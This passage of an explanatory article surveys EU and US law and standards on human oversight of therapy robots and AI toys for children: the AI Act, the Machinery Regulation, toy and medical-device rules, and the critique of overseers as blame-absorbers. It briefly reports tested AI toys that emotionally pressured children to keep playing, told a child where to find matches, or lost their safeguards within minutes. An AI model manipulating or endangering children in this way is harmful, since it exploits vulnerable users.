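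The Omnibus also left a large gap for existing products. A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the high-risk rules start can keep selling that model without meeting the rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A therapy robot that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore reach new clinics in 2032 without complying with Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. That deadline may help patients in some public hospitals, but not children at private clinics.

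### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the maker didn't intend this, and human supervision is not a defence. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

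The Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Milder pressure is harder to prosecute. The Miko 3 robot trembled when a tester wanted to leave, which would plainly put emotional pressure on a child, but an extra ten minutes of play is not significant harm. A regulator would probably need evidence of how such pressure affects children over months.

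### Supervisors under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) has the most detailed rules on supervision, but only for "autonomous mobile machinery", such as a robot that carries linen round a hospital. The supervisor watches from a distance, and not all the time. The supervisory function lets them only start the robot, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. These controls must work only when the supervisor can see where the robot is moving, directly or by camera. The robot must alert the supervisor to danger and can't operate while the supervisory function is off.

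This supervisor has much less power than DREAM's therapist, who could replace one action with another. The robot has to keep people safe by itself, even while it carries out the supervisor's order to move. That makes sense for a linen robot, where the main danger is a collision that sensors can detect, but the same arrangement would do little to stop a therapy robot from saying or doing the wrong thing.

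Under the regulation, someone who steers a robot by remote control, like the 1X employees who take over the NEO home robot, is a "driver", and different rules apply. For example, the heartbeat principle is a legal requirement for remote-controlled robots, which must stop automatically if they receive no valid signal within a set time.

Several requirements also apply to machines that stay in one place. A robot that works with varying levels of autonomy must tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. It must stay within its defined task and movement space. The rules on emergency stops resemble those in ISO 13850, and makers can omit the stop if it wouldn't reduce the risk.

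The rules on ergonomics match the evidence on attention unusually well. To reduce operators' stress and fatigue, makers have to take into account the principles of avoiding a work pace set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A robot that makes eight proposals a minute, each with a countdown, conflicts with both. These principles are not outright bans, but the robot's maker would have to explain why it had no better option.

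While a robot is learning from corrections, neither it nor its operator may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard. For example, a robot could learn when to praise a child, but not to swing its arms faster. Makers must also enable software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year.

The regulation doesn't cover machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories, or household appliances that come under EU electrical or radio law. The maker of a humanoid robot for household chores might argue that the robot is an appliance. If the maker succeeded, the rules on supervisors and drivers would not apply to a robot strong enough to hurt the person it works for.

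Article 14 doesn't apply directly to machinery, because the Omnibus moved machinery to the AI Act's list of products that are subject to few of its provisions. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Toys remain on the list of products that the Act covers more fully, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows.

### Toys and medical devices

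*Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) requires that toys not endanger anyone's health or safety when children use them as intended or in a foreseeable way. Makers must allow for how children behave, investigate complaints, and tell authorities and customers immediately if a toy turns out to be dangerous. Where necessary, they must warn buyers that a child should use the toy only with an adult present.

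In *Toy safety*, the European Parliament says that makers of digital toys should ensure, where appropriate, that the toys do not put children's mental health at risk. This could in principle cover a toy that frightens a child or makes the child dependent on it. But the lawmakers deliberately set no specific safety requirements for AI, leaving those hazards to the AI Act. According to the testing company Bureau Veritas, toys that meet the old rules and reach the market before August 2030 can stay on sale indefinitely.

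Medical-device law covers a robot if its maker intends it to treat a disease or alleviate a disability, for instance, but usually not if the maker labels the same robot "educational". Makers can certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, but software that guides treatment decisions normally falls into a higher class and needs a certificate from an independent assessor, called a notified body. A device that is also a machine must also meet the machinery requirements where they are more specific.

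This law does not require a clinician to approve each action either. But ISO 14971, the risk management standard that device makers use, requires them to verify that every protective measure works. If a maker relies on the therapist's veto to keep a child safe, it should therefore have to show that therapists can use the veto in time, which is a more direct requirement than any in Article 14.

### Voluntary standards and a robot teddy bear

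ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the main safety standard for personal-care robots. It covers robots that fetch and carry for people, support their movements or transport them, but not toys or medical devices, so it leaves out many of the robots that vulnerable users meet. It requires makers to assess the hazard of wrong autonomous decisions, alongside more familiar hazards such as collisions and falls. Its revision widens the scope to service robots in general. Compliance is voluntary, so a nursing home that wants a robot to meet the standard should require it in the contract and state which edition applies.

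The British standard BS 8611 covers non-physical harm. Its 2016 edition, since replaced, defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological well-being, society or the environment. Designers list the ethical hazards, judge how serious each risk is, and decide what to do about it.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, tried this on RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear that recognises its owner, crawls, tells stories and chats through an internet connection. Parents can also use it as a childminder, watching, listening and speaking through the bear from elsewhere. The assessment found 13 risks and rated four of them high:

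| High risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The child can't tell whether her parents are listening | A notification, and the parents' own voices when they speak |
| Parents rely too much on the childminder function | Remove the function |
| Hackers take over the bear | Strong encryption and passwords |
| Nobody can find out what caused an accident | A secure data recorder inside the bear |

The remedy for parents' reliance removes a means of human control, the childminder function, which lets a parent supervise from another room. Winfield and colleagues judged that this benefit did not make up for giving parents a reason to be in another room.

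The 13 risks in the assessment don't include the bear saying something harmful, an obvious omission now that this has turned out to be a central problem with real AI toys. The method therefore depends on which risks its users think to list. The ratings are also the team's own judgement, not measurements. For comparison, the team assessed Purrble, a real toy that calms down when a child strokes it. Purrble has no internet connection and doesn't use language, so several of RoboTed's worst risks can't arise.

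### The United States and UNICEF

American federal law regulates the data a talking toy may collect more strictly than what it may say. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, companies need a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, including recordings of their voices. Amended rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, also forbid them to keep this information indefinitely. The mandatory federal toy standard covers hazards such as small parts, flammability and noise. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots, but this inquiry set no rules.

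New York and California have gone further. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. A similar California law took effect in January 2026 and lets people sue if they are harmed. It also requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to AI. In the toy tests, some safeguards failed within 20 to 40 minutes, so a first reminder at three hours would come far too late. In January 2026, state senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the California law, proposed a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots.

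In August 2025, Illinois barred licensed therapy professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, detect their emotions, or make independent therapeutic decisions. A clinician must review and approve any treatment plan that AI suggests. A robot like DREAM's could well break the rules on therapeutic communication and emotion detection even if a therapist approved every action, so supervision may not be enough to make it lawful in Illinois.

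UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children*, revised in December 2025, asks governments and companies to put children's safety, privacy, development and best interests first, and to involve children in decisions about AI. It is not binding, and its main use is to raise the question of whether a child benefits from the robot at all, which most product laws do not address.

### A therapy robot in a clinic

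Suppose a clinic in the EU buys a small humanoid that plays imitation games with autistic children while a therapist supervises. The legal duties vary greatly with its label and software:

| How the maker sells it | Does it recognise emotions? | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment for autism | Yes | Yes, probably from December 2027 |
| Treatment for autism | No | Probably, from August 2028, if it needs an outside certificate |
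| Social-skills game | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Social-skills game | No | Probably not, unless a fault could endanger the child |

The child's setting is the same in all four cases, but a maker could avoid most of the duties by dropping the word "treatment" and removing the emotion-recognition software, even though a robot that can't recognise distress may need closer supervision. The machinery rules on supervisors probably wouldn't apply, because they cover mobile machinery and this robot stays on a table.

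A clinic that builds its own system by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk therapy tool can take on the legal duties of a maker. The chatbot's supplier normally has to help with documents and technical access. But if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, it doesn't have to help, and the clinic would be responsible for software it can't inspect.

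Whatever the classification, the clinic should be able to name the supervisor for each session and show that this person has practised with the controls and is allowed to stop the robot without asking anyone. Since August 2026, a clinic using software that reads emotions has also had to tell the people exposed to it. None of these product laws requires that the child have a stop control or that the robot comply with her refusal.

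### A talking toy at home

A talking teddy bear for a four-year-old is a toy, so its maker must control choking hazards and loud noises. Since August 2026, the maker has also had to make clear that the child is talking to AI, unless this is obvious, though it is uncertain how to explain this to a child that young.

Whether the bear is high-risk depends on how an authority classifies its chatbot. The maker could call the chatbot entertainment, like the music recommender in the European Commission's draft. A regulator could reply that a bear endangers a small child if it tells her where to find matches, and tests have shown that this can happen. The regulator's argument seems stronger. The maker can choose to do its own assessment of the toy using official standards, but the Commission considers that this choice doesn't affect the classification.

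Even if the bear is high-risk, nobody at home has a legal duty to oversee it, because the AI Act's duties for users of AI don't apply to personal, non-professional use. All the protection has to come from the maker, which can build in time limits and an off switch, or may simply print "use under adult supervision" on the box. That warning is unconvincing on a toy sold to keep a child company while her parents are busy.

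### Who takes the blame?

Some critics think a duty of oversight mainly provides someone to blame. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert named Walter complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the overseer a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the rest of the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them.

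Suppose a therapy robot makes 200 proposals in a session, the therapist misses one while comforting the child, and the child gets hurt. The maker's file would show that the therapist had a veto, a stop button, a training certificate and a written warning about relying on the robot too much, so on paper she alone would appear to have failed.

Defenders of the duty of human oversight can argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act places it first on the manufacturer, which must design a system that people can oversee "effectively". A company that gave a busy therapist one second to object would struggle to show that its robot met this requirement. Without such a rule, the company could sell a robot with no override at all, and a therapist can't add a stop button to a finished product.

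The reply is right about who has the duty, but the duty is too vague to resolve the critics' objections. Article 14 doesn't specify how many bad actions a supervisor should be able to catch, or under what conditions. A maker might meet the requirement on overreliance with a paragraph in the manual, which won't keep anyone alert. Authorities could fix this by asking for the kind of test evidence that medical-device makers already need. In such a test, ordinary therapists would try to catch deliberately bad proposals while looking after a child. Until authorities ask for this, a maker can formally comply with controls that few people could use in time.

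The EU's new Product Liability Directive may shift some of the burden to the robot's maker. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim from its maker without proving negligence, including for medically recognised psychological harm. This would help the child's family, but it wouldn't stop an employer or a professional body from disciplining the therapist. Before she agrees to supervise the robot, she would be wise to get the clinic to put in writing how many proposals a minute she has to check, and that she can switch the robot off when there are more.
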